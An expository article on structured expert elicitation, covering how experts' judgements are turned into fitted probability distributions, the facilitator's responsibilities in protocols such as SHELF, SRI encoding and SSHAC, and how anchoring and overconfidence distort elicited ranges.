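# The facilitator's role in expert elicitation, and fitting probability distributions to experts' judgements

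## How a few judgements become a probability distribution

Expert elicitation is a structured way of turning what experts know about an uncertain quantity into a probability distribution. People use it when a decision depends on a number that nobody has measured or can measure in time. Engineers have used it for nuclear waste stores and dams, and environmental modellers for the inputs of their models. In medicine it is close to routine, at least in loose forms. In *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024) cite a review in which 23 of 25 company submissions to NICE, which appraises treatments for Britain's health service, relied on some kind of expert elicitation.

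A single best estimate is much easier to collect than a distribution, but it can hide a risk that a risk manager needs to know about. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014) gives an example. Suppose a spray leaves 2% of mosquitoes alive, and a second application leaves 2% of the survivors. Multiplying the two gives 0.04%, which is below the 0.05% at which trouble starts. But suppose the 2% was only the middle of a range, with every value from 0% to 4% equally likely, and the second application works exactly as well as the first. The expected share of survivors is then 0.053%, and the chance that the true share is above 0.05% is about 44%.

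In elicitation, a probability measures a person's degree of belief. It cannot be a frequency over many repetitions in this example, because the survival rate has one true value. For EFSA, giving an event a probability of 0.4 means judging it exactly as likely as drawing a red ball from a bag that holds two red balls and three white ones.

### One quantity, drawn two ways

EFSA's running example is the share of dairy cows in some region that carry a disease. This share, X, is the quantity of interest. It has a single true value, which the experts do not know because nobody has tested every cow.

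A cumulative distribution function (CDF) is one way to draw an expert's uncertainty about X. The horizontal axis shows values of X from 0 to 1, and the curve's height at each value is the probability that X is at or below it, so the curve rises from 0 to 1. In EFSA's example, the height at 0.1 is about 0.3, which means the expert sees roughly a 30% chance that no more than a tenth of the cows carry the disease.

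The probability density shows the same belief in another form. The area under it between two values is the probability that X lies between them, so its height at a single point means little by itself. Between 0.3 and 0.5 the area is about 0.1. Most people find the density easier to read because its peak marks the most probable values (here around 0.1) and its lopsidedness is easy to see. The long slope to the right means that the expert thinks X is more likely to be above 0.1 than below it, which is hard to see on the CDF.

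A quantile is the value below which X lies with a stated probability. Reading across from that probability on the vertical axis of the CDF to the curve, and then down to the horizontal axis, gives the quantile. A probability of 0.5 gives the median, which is about 15% on this curve, so the expert thinks X is as likely to be above 15% as below it. Probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75 give about 9% and 23%. These two values and the median are the quartiles, which divide the possible values into four ranges that the expert considers equally probable.

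An elicited point is one judgement by an expert that pairs a value with a cumulative probability, which gives one point on the expert's cumulative distribution function (CDF). For example, an expert who says "My median is 15%" has given the point (0.15, 0.5). A facilitator can get such a point by naming a value and asking for its cumulative probability, or by naming a probability and asking for the value.

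The curve itself has a formula. It belongs to the beta distributions, whose densities are proportional to

x^(a−1) · (1 − x)^(b−1)

for x between 0 and 1. The numbers a and b are the parameters, and different choices give humps of different width and position. A set of distributions like this, alike in mathematical form and different only in a few parameters, is a parametric family. The normal and the log-normal are two others. EFSA's curve is the beta with a = 2 and b = 10, which works out to

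density: f(x) = 110 · x · (1 − x)^9

CDF: F(x) = 1 − (1 − x)^10 · (1 + 10x)

Once somebody has chosen the family, two numbers fix the height of the curve everywhere.

### Why experts give only a few numbers

EFSA calls it hopeless to ask the expert for a and b directly, for reasons that are clear from the formula. Asking for the mean and the variance is hardly better. In the cow example they are 0.17 and 0.01, and even an expert who easily understands both pictures may struggle to explain where those figures come from. An expert could perhaps draw the density freehand, but somebody would then have to convert the drawing into numbers and decide how literally to take each bump in the curve.

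That leaves points on the CDF. An expert could supply fifty of them, but people tire, and each answer biases the next towards it. Experts' judgements are also coarse. EFSA remarks that no expert can tell a probability of 0.23076 from one of 0.23. After the first handful, further answers probably reflect fatigue and a wish to be consistent more than knowledge.

Two points are enough to fix a distribution from a two-parameter family, but they can't show whether the family was a good choice, for instance whether the expert's belief is symmetric or skewed. EFSA therefore asks for at least three points, and always at least one more than the family has parameters. *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* (Hanea, Hemming and Nane, 2021) also gives three as the typical number. A common set has five numbers: the three quartiles and the two ends of a plausible range, outside which the expert would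 be very surprised to find the true value. The two ends are mainly there to make the expert think widely at the start. The distribution is fitted to the quartiles, and the range is used at most to set outer limits.

Software has to fill in the distribution between and beyond the elicited points. Someone chooses a family of distributions, and the program finds the member that fits the points most closely, usually by least squares. *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation* (2026) describes this practice as standard across the literature.

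### Who takes part

The client needs the distribution for a decision or model. The experts know about the quantity, but most have never put a probability on anything. The facilitator, whom EFSA calls the elicitor, runs the elicitation and is an expert in the process rather than the quantity. A recorder writes down what the group considered and why it settled on its numbers. The analyst designs the exercise, works on the results and usually runs the software.

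Most current advice is to use between four and ten experts. Some projects add specialist advisers, who explain one piece of the evidence but make no judgements about the quantity being estimated. EFSA's worked example, on bacteria in imported food, has four experts (including a transport scheduler and a border inspector) and two advisers, a microbiologist and a food scientist.

One person may fill several of these roles. Hanea and colleagues allow a single person to do all the organising work, though they would prefer the analyst and the facilitator to have no stake in the decision. In the extreme case, a scientist works alone to write down her own uncertainty about a model input. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, treats her as both facilitator and expert. He admits that the comparison is artificial but thinks it useful, because she should question her own first answers as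 carefully as a facilitator would question someone else's.

### The usual order of work

Most elicitations go through much the same steps: defining the quantity, reviewing the evidence, training the experts, collecting private judgements, discussing them, fitting a distribution and checking it. O'Hagan illustrates all of them with a real one-day workshop he ran in July 2014 for a project advising the British government on demand for health care in 2035. He used SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, a package of templates and software that he and Jeremy Oakley developed. According to its website, SHELF is meant for situations where hard data are sparse.

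The project needed the number of long-term conditions, such as diabetes and heart disease, among people aged 85 and over in 2035. There were already good data on the rate of such conditions in 2012 and official projections of the population's size, so the experts judged only the percentage change in the rate per thousand people. Defining a quantity often involves separating what is already known from what the experts need to judge. The wording must also be precise enough that every expert reads it the same way, and in SHELF all of them must agree to it before anyone gives a number.

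Next, before a SHELF workshop, the organisers assemble a dossier of the relevant data. The experts read a draft and add whatever they think is missing. People rely on the evidence that comes to mind most easily, often their own recent work, and a shared dossier lets them review the rest.

Training covers what a probability judgement is and includes a practice round, ideally on a quantity whose true value the facilitator knows. Experts often object at this stage that they know too little to state a distribution. EFSA suggests responding with two absurd distributions for the European Central Bank's interest rate a year ahead. One rules out anything below 1.25% or above 1.75%, and the other spreads belief evenly from 0% to 10,000%. Even non-economists can reject both, and elicitation means finding where between such extremes a person's belief lies. In O'Hagan's workshop, the preparation took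 all morning, and work on the quantity itself began at 2:15 pm.

Each of the five experts then privately wrote down a plausible range, a median, and lower and upper quartiles. The facilitator revealed the answers, which differed widely, and the experts explained their reasons to one another. After the discussion, they agreed on three probabilities for the group.

The software fitted standard families of distributions to those three probabilities. The group first considered a Student-t distribution, which is symmetric and has heavier tails than the normal, but rejected it because their judgements were skewed. They chose a log-normal shifted to start at −2%. At the check, the facilitator pointed out that this curve gave no probability to a fall of more than 2%. The experts agreed that this limit might be unrealistic, but were content to ignore the possibility of a larger fall. If they had objected,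 they could have revised their judgements or tried another family, so a group may go through the last steps more than once.

Some elicitations depart from this order. When the experts never meet, there is no discussion, and the analyst fits a curve to each expert's answers and then combines the curves.

### Two ways to misrepresent the experts

The procedure can go wrong during the session. EFSA points out that the word "elicitation" is slightly misleading because it suggests drawing out something that was already there. Experts construct a judgement when asked, rather than recalling a finished distribution, and the wording and order of the questions affect the result. In a group, a junior expert may also defer to a senior one, or a forceful speaker may persuade the others of a point that the evidence does not support. The experts may therefore give sincere numbers that poorly reflect what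 they knew.

Fitting a distribution can also introduce error, even if every judgement was sound. Suppose an expert on the dairy cows gave only the three quartiles, 9%, 15% and 23%. EFSA's beta curve passes almost exactly through them, but it also implies a 3% chance that more than 40% of the cows carry the disease, which the expert never said. A log-normal distribution fitted to the same quartiles puts that chance at about 7%. The expert gave no reason to prefer either figure, yet choosing the log-normal over the beta more than doubles the estimated risk of a severe outbreak. This matters if the client's decision depends on that risk.

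This is the usual situation. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025), a survey of elicitation for clinical trials, covered 41 publications and found only 8 that did not end in a parametric distribution. Where the chosen family fitted badly, researchers often seem to have kept it for mathematical convenience. Neither kind of damage is visible in the finished curve, which is as smooth as one that represents the experts' judgements accurately.

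### The main protocols

Practitioners have developed protocols to address these problems, especially the first. A protocol is a complete set of choices about how to run an elicitation, and four recur throughout the literature.

- In SHELF, experts judge privately, discuss their differences with a facilitator, and then agree on the one distribution that a rational impartial observer of the discussion might hold.
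- In Cooke's classical model, experts do not discuss their judgements, and a formula combines their distributions, giving more weight to those who did better on test questions with known answers.
- In probabilistic Delphi, experts answer in two or more anonymous rounds, see a summary of the group's answers between rounds, and leave the final combination to an equally weighted average.
- In IDEA, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", experts make private estimates, discuss them with a facilitator, and revise them privately before a formula combines the results.

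Sahlin, Álvarez Sánchez and colleagues (2024) report in *Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation (EKE)* that EFSA's working groups often use a "semi-formal" method. It is related to SHELF but simpler, with the group's members serving as the experts.

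## What a facilitator is responsible for

The facilitator is responsible for the process the experts use to reach their numbers, but the experts remain responsible for the numbers themselves. A facilitator needs to know how people misjudge probabilities and have no stake in whether the answer is high or low. O'Hagan, in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, considers skill in managing the process as important as the experts' knowledge of the quantity.

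The facilitator's job resembles several familiar ones but differs from each. The chair of a meeting also shares out speaking time, but a chair usually wants the meeting to end in agreement, while a facilitator has to worry when agreement comes too easily. A subject expert gives an opinion about the quantity, but a facilitator who has one keeps it to herself. A survey interviewer reads everyone the same question and writes down the reply, whereas a facilitator tests the reply and gives the expert a chance to change it. The analyst who will put the distribution into a model needs one the model can use, and may be tempted to settle for whatever the software handles easily.

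### The interviewer at SRI

The Decision Analysis Group at Stanford Research Institute (SRI) developed an early, detailed version of the facilitator's role. Its consultants interviewed people in client organisations about sales, costs and other uncertain quantities, and called the process "encoding". Spetzler and Staël Von Holstein (1975) described the method in *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis*. They had presented a conference version in 1972, which Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*.

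The interview has five phases. The interviewer begins by explaining the task and looking for reasons why the expert might want to distort the answer. Next, they define the quantity precisely. They then go over the evidence and assumptions behind the expert's view before the interviewer asks for probabilities. Finally, the expert checks the resulting curve, partly by choosing between pairs of bets that should look equally attractive if the curve is right. Staël von Holstein and Matheson (1978), in *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions*, say the interview usually takes 30 to 90 minutes. In about half of their cases, the preliminaries took longer than the probability questions.

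The manual includes a sample interview, closely modelled on a real one, that shows why the preliminaries take so long. Ed Smallcastle, who works in marketing, has to judge the yearly sales of a new machine, THETA. He mentions that as a salesman he beat his own estimates by 400% every year, which suggests a habit of estimating low. He also badly wants management to approve the machine. The interviewer notes both motives, points out that a low estimate could make the project look not worth doing, and tells Smallcastle that stating a probability does not commit him to a sales target. Without this discussion, the interviewer would have recorded answers shaped by those motives rather than by what Smallcastle believed about sales.

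SRI's interviewer saw one expert at a time and did not weigh experts against each other. The decision maker did that, and could accept an expert's distribution or modify it. But the interviewer could also be the analyst responsible for the whole decision study, so even in this early design one person might do two of the jobs.

### Three hard cases

O'Hagan allows scientists to elicit distributions from themselves, which leaves them without an independent facilitator. In their 1972 paper, Spetzler and Staël von Holstein call it "dangerous" for people to assign a distribution without an analyst's help, even if they are well trained in statistics, because serious biases are hard to avoid alone. In 1978, Staël von Holstein and Matheson said more mildly that the practice often leads to poor assignments. This is the view of consultants who drew largely on their own interviews and had an interest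 in the interviewer's importance. Their reasoning is still plausible, because a scientist working alone can write down a definition and list the evidence, but she is unlikely to notice evidence she has forgotten. Working alone is easiest to defend when the final decision barely depends on the elicited distribution.

A facilitator who knows the subject well can follow the arguments and may spot a misread data set. But the experts are aware of her knowledge, so she risks giving an opinion just by looking surprised at one figure and nodding at the next. She can reduce the risk by asking freely about evidence while never proposing a value. If her own view would add something the panel lacks, she should hand over the facilitation and take part as an expert.

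The facilitator may be one of the client's own employees. The client usually engages the facilitator, so being paid by the client cannot in itself be disqualifying. According to *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, the facilitator chooses the protocol in collaboration with the client, so the client also has a legitimate say in the design. The concern is whether the facilitator's standing depends on the result. A ministry's statistician could reasonably run an elicitation on future demand for health care, but a product manager should not run one on sales of her own product. An employee whose superiors openly hope for a particular answer falls between these two cases. Declaring that hope in the record helps, but an outsider would be safer.

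### Deciding what to ask, and whom

Much of the facilitator's work comes before the experts meet. If a model has dozens of uncertain inputs, there will not be time to elicit them all properly. O'Hagan describes a screening method that EFSA recommends. The project team gives each input a rough best estimate m and a rough uncertainty s, so that the true value is "likely" to lie between m − s and m + s. The team runs the model with every input at its m, then moves one input at a time to m − s and m + s and notes how far the output shifts. The inputs that shift it most go to a full elicitation. A normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s is enough for those that make no material difference.

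Each remaining quantity needs an unambiguous definition. SRI's interviewers tested definitions by imagining a clairvoyant who knows the future but will not answer a vague question. "The price of wheat" fails this test because the clairvoyant would have to ask which wheat, on what date, at which exchange, and whether the buying or selling price is meant. The closing price of durum wheat at a named exchange on a named day passes. The 1972 paper also advises using units the expert already thinks in. In the oil industry these might be gallons, barrels or tank cars, depending on the person's job, and the analyst can convert them afterwards. The outcome should also be outside the expert's control, so that the forecast doesn't get mixed up with a plan.

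People can interpret a definition differently even when it seems clear. In the THETA interview, the two men agree early on that they are discussing domestic sales in a year when the product has reached maturity. Smallcastle gives 2,000 as a very high figure. The interviewer then asks what could push sales above that, and learns that Smallcastle has been thinking only of the accounting market, although the machine might have other uses. When Smallcastle includes those, he raises his high figure to 3,000. He had been answering a narrower question than the interviewer meant to ask, and the interviewer could not have known this from the first figure alone.

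O'Hagan recommends about four to eight experts for a SHELF workshop. That is generally enough to cover the range of opinion in a field, and a larger group tends to lengthen the discussion without adding much. The five experts in his health-care workshop were a statistician who modelled chronic disease, a director of public health, an officer for the allied health professions, a health policy analyst and an epidemiologist.

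He also advises choosing experts who will listen to one another and take account of what they hear. He advises against inviting anyone who will naturally defer to another member of the group, because pressing that person for an independent view is likely to be unproductive and uncomfortable. Both recommendations follow from SHELF's reliance on discussion. Deference does not matter in Cooke's method or Delphi. Stubbornness does not matter in Cooke's method either, but it is still a problem in Delphi, which relies on experts revising their answers.

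Following the advice to choose good listeners can exclude an unpopular but well-supported view, because the only person who holds it may be someone colleagues call stubborn. A panel without such people will also agree more easily. O'Hagan suggests inviting a very senior expert with fixed opinions to submit judgements in writing, for the others to consider at the workshop. The panel can then still consider the expert's argument, although the expert is not there to defend it.

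The facilitator also needs to address conflicts of interest at this stage. It may be impossible to exclude everyone who has one, since the people who know most about a drug or a machine have often worked on it. The facilitator can at least ask the experts to declare their interests, and can discuss openly with them who gains from a high or a low answer, as the SRI interviewer did with Smallcastle.

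### The dossier and the training

When experts explain their first judgements during the session, the facilitator encourages them to point to specific items in the evidence dossier. In SHELF, the first draft of the dossier is based on the client's own research. This is a good reason to take the experts' additions seriously, because a client who prefers one answer may more easily remember the studies that support it.

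*Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters*, the review of 41 publications on clinical trials, reports a concern that experts who have just read earlier results in a dossier may treat the elicitation as a test in which they have to match those results. To counter this, one team in the review told its experts that it wanted their own opinions, which might differ from the published evidence for many reasons. This seems better than withholding the evidence, which would leave each expert to rely on whatever came to mind. The facilitator also cannot be sure that the experts have read the dossier. Going through it at the meeting solves this problem and lets the experts name missing studies while there is still time to discuss them.

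Remote training has the same weakness. In EFSA's first attempt at a probabilistic Delphi, the organisers emailed detailed instructions to the experts, whose judgements showed that they had either not read the instructions or not fully understood them. That failure led to an online course for experts. O'Hagan still thinks a SHELF group needs a practice exercise at the workshop, because a course taken alone cannot prepare people to make judgements as a group.

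The clinical-trials review found that only 22 of the 41 publications reported training the experts. Publications on rare diseases reported it much more often (12 of 14) than those on other conditions (10 of 27). The review counts many things as training, including dossiers, introductions to probability and sample questionnaires, so experts probably practised making probability judgements in fewer than 22 of the projects. But some teams may have trained their experts without reporting it.

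Some old evidence suggests that training would have helped them modestly. In a 1976 paper that Howard and Matheson also reprinted, E. C. Capen describes giving a ten-question quiz to more than 1,200 members of a society of petroleum engineers. He asked for ranges that would contain the true answer with a stated probability. About 68% of the ranges missed the answer, whatever probability he stated. He then warned one group of 143 people about this before they began and asked them for 90% ranges. On average, their ranges missed about five and a half of the ten answers, when they should have missed one.

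Repeated practice did somewhat better. Capen reports that when SRI staff asked groups for 98% ranges, the first attempts contained the truth about half the time. After several quizzes the figure reached 70% but went no higher. The questions were mostly general knowledge, and O'Hagan points out that quiz writers may unconsciously pick facts with surprising answers, which would make anyone look overconfident. But Capen says that the SRI results were no better when the questions came from the participants' own company report. A facilitator who has trained the experts should still expect their ranges to be too narrow, and should keep challenging those ranges during the session.

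### What goes into the record

SHELF's templates divide the record into two kinds of form. The first lists the people present, their fields, any conflicts of interest and the training they received. The facilitator or recorder then completes the second for each quantity, with the definition, the evidence, the judgements and the main points of the discussion. The second form leaves out names, so readers cannot tell who said what.

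Leaving names off the remarks in the record lets an expert depart from her employer's published position, or change her mind, without having to defend it afterwards. This protects experts less in a small group, because if the list includes only one epidemiologist, a reader may guess who made a remark about epidemiology. The experts should also confirm that the facilitator's summaries are fair, since outsiders will rely on the record to learn what was discussed.

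O'Hagan acknowledges that his record omits the health-care group's reasons for one of its judgements. The group agreed on a probability of 0.2 that the rate of long-term conditions would rise by more than 4%. This looks low, because only one of the five experts had put the probability below 0.25 in their private judgements. O'Hagan questioned the figure at the time, and the experts had reasons for keeping it, but nobody wrote them down. He concedes that a reader will rightly wonder whether the judgement is defensible. The experts may have learned something in the discussion that justified 0.2, or they may have talked one another into it, and readers cannot tell which from the record.

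### A facilitator who also judges the evidence

American earthquake specialists gave the facilitator a much larger role. In 1989 two studies estimated how often earthquakes of various strengths would shake the sites of nuclear power plants in the eastern United States. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory carried out one for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) sponsored the other. Both used many experts, yet their average results differed significantly for most sites, and several years of investigation produced no fully satisfactory explanation.

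The two sponsors and the Department of Energy then set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which began work in 1993. Its guidelines, *Recommendations for PSHA* (probabilistic seismic hazard analysis), deal mainly with how to use experts. In a summary by the committee's members, *Use of Technical Expert Panels*, Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1998) conclude that PSHA studies commonly disagree because of their procedures rather than their earth science. Practitioners strongly felt that this was true of the Livermore and EPRI studies, but nobody had demonstrated it.

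SSHAC found that earlier projects had confused the roles of their experts. It distinguished the proponent, who argues for a particular model, from the evaluator, who assesses all the credible models. It also defined a third role, the technical integrator, who combines these assessments to represent the views of the informed scientific community as a whole. For most questions, one integrator or a small team can do this without a formal panel. For the most complex and contentious ones, SSHAC adds a panel of experts and a technical facilitator/integrator (TFI), who leads the panel's discussions and is responsible for the combined result. Budnitz and colleagues expect the TFI usually to be a team of two or three people who together know the earth science, the hazard calculations and how to elicit judgements.

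They explain the need for this with a case from an earlier study. One expert was certain that earthquakes of intensity XII, the top of the Modified Mercalli scale, would occur throughout the northeastern United States. Equal weighting on a panel of five would give that opinion a weight of one fifth. But if the panel members, including that expert, agree that only one in a hundred specialists would take such earthquakes seriously, the TFI may give the opinion a weight of one hundredth. This is because the aim is to represent the whole community, and the panel is only a small sample of it.

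This shows what a strictly neutral facilitator could miss. Five people can be unrepresentative by chance, and a facilitator who may only pass on their views cannot correct for that. Budnitz and colleagues also complain that earlier studies spread responsibility for the combined result too widely, and that sponsors had fixed the formula for combining judgements before seeing any of them. The TFI role gives somebody the authority to respond to what the panel says.

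The argument for neutrality is that this authority is hard to supervise. The person who decides which points the group should discuss further can unintentionally steer it towards a favourite model. If she also sets the weights, the experts can no longer serve as a check on her. Budnitz and colleagues ask how anyone could reduce the outlier's weight without imposing the TFI's own judgement. SSHAC insists that the TFI is not a "super-expert" with the final say on whose science is better. It wants discussions that make equal weights reasonable and a result that the panel can endorse. It also strongly recommends that independent reviewers take part during the work instead of reading a report at the end.

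With these limits, the two designs are closer than they first appear. In the earthquake example, the figure of one in a hundred comes from the panel, including the outlier. A SHELF facilitator challenges group judgements that look unreasonable, and O'Hagan (2023) titles one part of his talk *Expert knowledge elicitation with SHELF* "The facilitator is not passive". The designs still differ in who makes the final decision about how much an opinion should count, which is the experts in SHELF but can be the TFI in SSHAC's procedure.

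For most projects the neutral role is the better choice. The experts can discount a weak argument themselves after hearing it out, and a facilitator with no say in the result is easier to trust. An evaluating facilitator makes sense when the result has to represent an entire scientific community and the sponsor can pay for the safeguards, which few can. A review panel of the National Academies called the full procedure costly and expected it to be used almost only for major critical facilities. It has remained in use in that field, and Ake, Munson and colleagues have since revised it in *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies*.

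### Whether the documents are enough

Most projects have neither a TFI nor an experienced facilitator. According to SHELF's website, an untrained facilitator who reads and carefully follows the documentation should be able to carry out a competent elicitation. But O'Hagan, who helped to write that documentation, says in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* that the protocol requires an experienced facilitator, and in the 2023 talk he says that facilitators need practice to become competent and confident.

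Neither position is supported by a comparison of trained and untrained facilitators. O'Hagan also discloses that he is a consultant who provides training and advice on SHELF, so he has an interest in people using the package and paying to learn it. Readers therefore have to judge his statements by how well they fit the work that facilitators do.

The documents cover much of the facilitator's job, with slides for each judgement, an example dossier and templates that make it hard to skip a step. A careful beginner with one cooperative expert could probably get a long way with them. They help less when a senior expert is dominating the room, or when three people have agreed on a number because they want to stop for lunch. The facilitator then has to notice the problem and decide at once whether to interrupt. Even a man who had helped design the template left out the reasons for a doubtful probability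 when he used it.

O'Hagan accepts elicitation without a trained facilitator when the purpose does not need such high standards, for instance when the decision depends little on the quantity being elicited. This seems a sensible limit. A beginner can start with the documents, a single expert and an input that matters little, but should watch or assist at several workshops before leading a group of experts who disagree and whose answer will decide something important.

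## Asking for numbers without suggesting them

A facilitator can elicit a point on an expert's probability distribution in two ways. In a quantile question, the facilitator gives a probability and the expert supplies the value, as in "What percentage is the true share of infected cows equally likely to be above or below?" In a probability question, the facilitator gives the value and the expert supplies the probability, as in "How likely is it that more than 20% of the cows are infected?" Soares and colleagues call methods that use quantile questions "variable interval" methods and those that use probability questions "fixed interval" methods.

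Experts' answers can depend on which kind of question the facilitator uses, as they did when researchers surveying AI experts fixed the year in some questions and the probability in others. In theory the choice should make no difference. An expert whose beliefs matched EFSA's beta curve for the dairy cows would answer both kinds from the same curve, giving a median of 15% and a 32% chance of more than 20%.

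Probability questions are particularly likely to suggest a number to the expert because the facilitator has to choose the value to ask about. An expert who hears "more than 20%" then has 20% in mind, even if she had been thinking of figures around 5%.

### How a number in the question moves the answer

When people make a numerical judgement, they often start from a value they already have in mind and adjust it, usually by too little. This is called anchoring, and the starting value is the anchor. In *Developing a reference protocol for structured expert elicitation in health-care decision-making*, Bojke, Soares and colleagues (2021) review the evidence and report that even arbitrary numbers affect people's judgements.

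O'Hagan tested anchoring on people taking his courses, and describes the results in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*. He told them that 52.0 million people in England and Wales had answered the question on religion in the 2011 census, and that 33.2 million of these said they were Christian. The other 18.8 million included Muslims, Hindus, people with no religion and several other groups. Participants gave the probability that more than 8 million were Muslims, and the probability that more than 2 million were. One version of the exercise asked about 8 million first, and the other asked about 2 million first. Participants answered the first question before seeing the second, and could not go back to change an answer.

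About 90 people answered each version, in ten courses over four years. Those who began with 8 million gave higher probabilities on average to both questions. The pattern held in every course, apart from a single reversal in one. O'Hagan assigned the versions at random within each course, but he points out that the participants were not a random sample from a defined population, so a formal statistical analysis could only be indicative. This makes it hard to say how large the effect would be elsewhere. There is less doubt that the effect exists, because the groups had widely varying backgrounds and nearly all of them showed it.

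Some participants may have taken 8 million as a hint, reasoning that a lecturer would be unlikely to ask about a number far from the truth. That would be more a sensible inference than a failure to adjust. The distinction matters little to a facilitator, because either way the expert's answer depends partly on a number the facilitator picked.

Both versions used probability questions, however, so the experiment cannot show that quantile questions do better. *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* (Abbas, Budescu and colleagues, 2008) compared the two types directly. Some questions fixed a probability on a wheel and asked for the matching value, and others fixed a value and asked for its probability. Fixing the value gave slightly but consistently more accurate results and was a little faster, and most participants preferred it. According to Bojke and colleagues, the participants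 were students judging things like local temperatures and the Dow Jones index, and a later study by other researchers found relatively little improvement from fixing values.

These results may be compatible with O'Hagan's, because a single value far from the expert's own pulls her answers in one direction, whereas values spread across the whole range pull them both ways. *More-Or-Less Elicitation* gives this some support. Its method has people make repeated comparisons on a computer instead of estimating directly, and the program works out the range that their choices have not ruled out. Across four experiments, the method greatly reduced overconfidence and gave more accurate best guesses than direct estimation, even though the comparisons showed people many values. But nobody in these studies varied the number and placement of the values to test whether the spread explained the results.

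The safest rule is therefore that a facilitator should not name a value to an expert who has not yet given any of her own. This applies to remarks as well as questions. Mentioning last year's figure just before asking for a median could have the same effect as the 8 million. So could an on-screen slider with a pre-set starting value, which Bojke and colleagues advise against.

### Why ranges come out too narrow

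Quantile questions avoid giving the expert a value, but the answers can still be inaccurate, especially when the probability is close to 0 or 1. The usual error is overconfidence, meaning that the stated ranges contain the true value less often than they should. Capen's petroleum engineers were overconfident in the quiz described earlier. O'Hagan cites studies in which as few as 65% of people's 95% intervals contained the true value.

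Anchoring may partly explain why experts give ranges that are too narrow. If people give a best estimate first and then work outwards from it, they may stop too soon. Experts may also narrow their ranges to look knowledgeable, although fear of being wrong can have the opposite effect. Small probabilities are also hard to judge. For a 95% interval, an expert has to choose limits that the true value has only a 5% chance of falling outside. O'Hagan suspects that people instead give a range in which the quantity is "very likely" to lie, and would give the same range if asked for a 99% interval.

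He tried this on his most recent course. Participants had to imagine driving a taxi from Great Missenden to Heathrow, to arrive by 17:45 on a Friday. The route was 22 miles, including 5 on the M25 motorway, and Google Maps gave 33 minutes in usual traffic. In one version of the exercise, participants first gave a time that they were 95% confident the journey would not exceed. In the other, they first gave an upper bound that they were "almost sure" of. The average first answer was about 90 minutes in both versions.

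When participants then gave the other bound, they adjusted in the right direction, upwards from 95% to "almost sure" and downwards from "almost sure" to 95%. So they knew that the two phrases meant different things, but this did not affect the first number they gave. O'Hagan notes that this was a single small sample, which he hopes to replicate. That caution matters more here than in the census exercise, because the two averages were about the same and a small sample can easily miss a real difference. The exercise suggests only that an analyst who treats such an answer as a 95% bound is giving it a precision that the participant did not intend. It does not show that 90 minutes was too short.

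Asking for the lower and upper bounds separately can reduce overconfidence somewhat. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2020) describes two earlier findings. Soll and Klayman found that people were less overconfident when they gave the two bounds separately than when they gave a single 80% range. Teigen and Jørgensen asked some people for both bounds and others for only one, and found that combining the single bounds produced a wider interval than asking one person for both. A plausible reason is that someone looking only for a high value searches for reasons the quantity might be high, and then has to search again for reasons it might be low.

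### Letting the expert choose the confidence

If people cannot produce a range to match a stated percentage, they can instead give a range and then say how confident they are in it. Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, tested a four-step question that does this. The expert gives a realistic lower limit, a realistic upper limit and a best guess, and then rates her confidence that the truth lies between the limits. They compared it with a three-point question, which also asks for the limits and best guess but sets the confidence level in advance, for example at 80%.

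Speirs-Bridge and colleagues ran three studies, with 21, 24 and 34 participants. Epidemiologists and public health experts predicted rates of infectious disease, and ecologists and biologists predicted populations of marine invertebrates. Overall, the experts' 80% intervals contained the truth 68.1% of the time, which the researchers describe as a substantial improvement on earlier studies. In two of the studies, the four-step question appeared to reduce overconfidence more than the three-point one, by 0.61 standard deviations. The uncertainty range is 0.04 to 1.18, so the benefit could be large or close to zero. The evidence is valuable because the participants were experts making predictions in their own fields, which is rare in this literature.

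Comparing intervals is awkward when one expert has stated 60% confidence and another 90%. Analysts get round this by rescaling each interval to a common level. Mandel and colleagues give the formula, in which L and U are the limits, B the best guess, C the expert's stated confidence and S the level the analyst wants:

new lower limit = B − (B − L) · S/C

new upper limit = B + (U − B) · S/C

Suppose an expert on the dairy cows gives limits of 5% and 30%, a best guess of 15% and a confidence of 60%. Rescaling the interval to 80% confidence stretches each side by a third, giving limits of about 1.7% and 35%. The formula is convenient, but it isn't based on the shape of anyone's probability distribution. If she had stated a confidence of 50%, the new lower limit would be −1%, which is impossible. For a normal distribution, going from 60% to 80% requires stretching the interval by about half rather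 than a third. Some rescaled intervals will therefore look overconfident partly because of the formula.

A more basic limitation is that the four answers do not determine a distribution, as *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, a case study that used the four-step question, acknowledges. The question does not specify whether the best guess is a mean, a median or a mode. An expert who is 60% confident in her limits also has not said how the other 40% is split between values below and above them. The three-point question can do better. *Are Experts Well-Calibrated?* explains that analysts often tie its bounds to particular percentiles and treat the best estimate as a median, which gives three points on a CDF. A facilitator would have to ask further questions to get as much from the four-step format.

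### The SHELF sequence

In SHELF, the facilitator also begins by asking for bounds, but attaches no probability to them. After that, the facilitator asks the expert only to divide the possible values into ranges that she considers equally likely.

Suppose again that the quantity is the share of infected cows. The expert first writes down a plausible range in private, say 3% to 35%. It does not matter whether she thinks of this as a 95% or a 99% range, because nobody will treat it as either. This step is meant to counter overconfidence, and it comes first so that she has no earlier estimate to anchor on.

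The facilitator then challenges the bounds by asking the expert to imagine that somebody has determined the true share and reports that it is 37%, which is above the expert's upper bound. If the range is wide enough, the expert should think the report is most likely wrong, because of a faulty method or a mistake in passing on the result. If the expert could believe the report, the range is too narrow and the upper bound should be raised, perhaps to 45%. This is easier than judging a 5% probability, because the expert only has to decide whether a particular report is believable.

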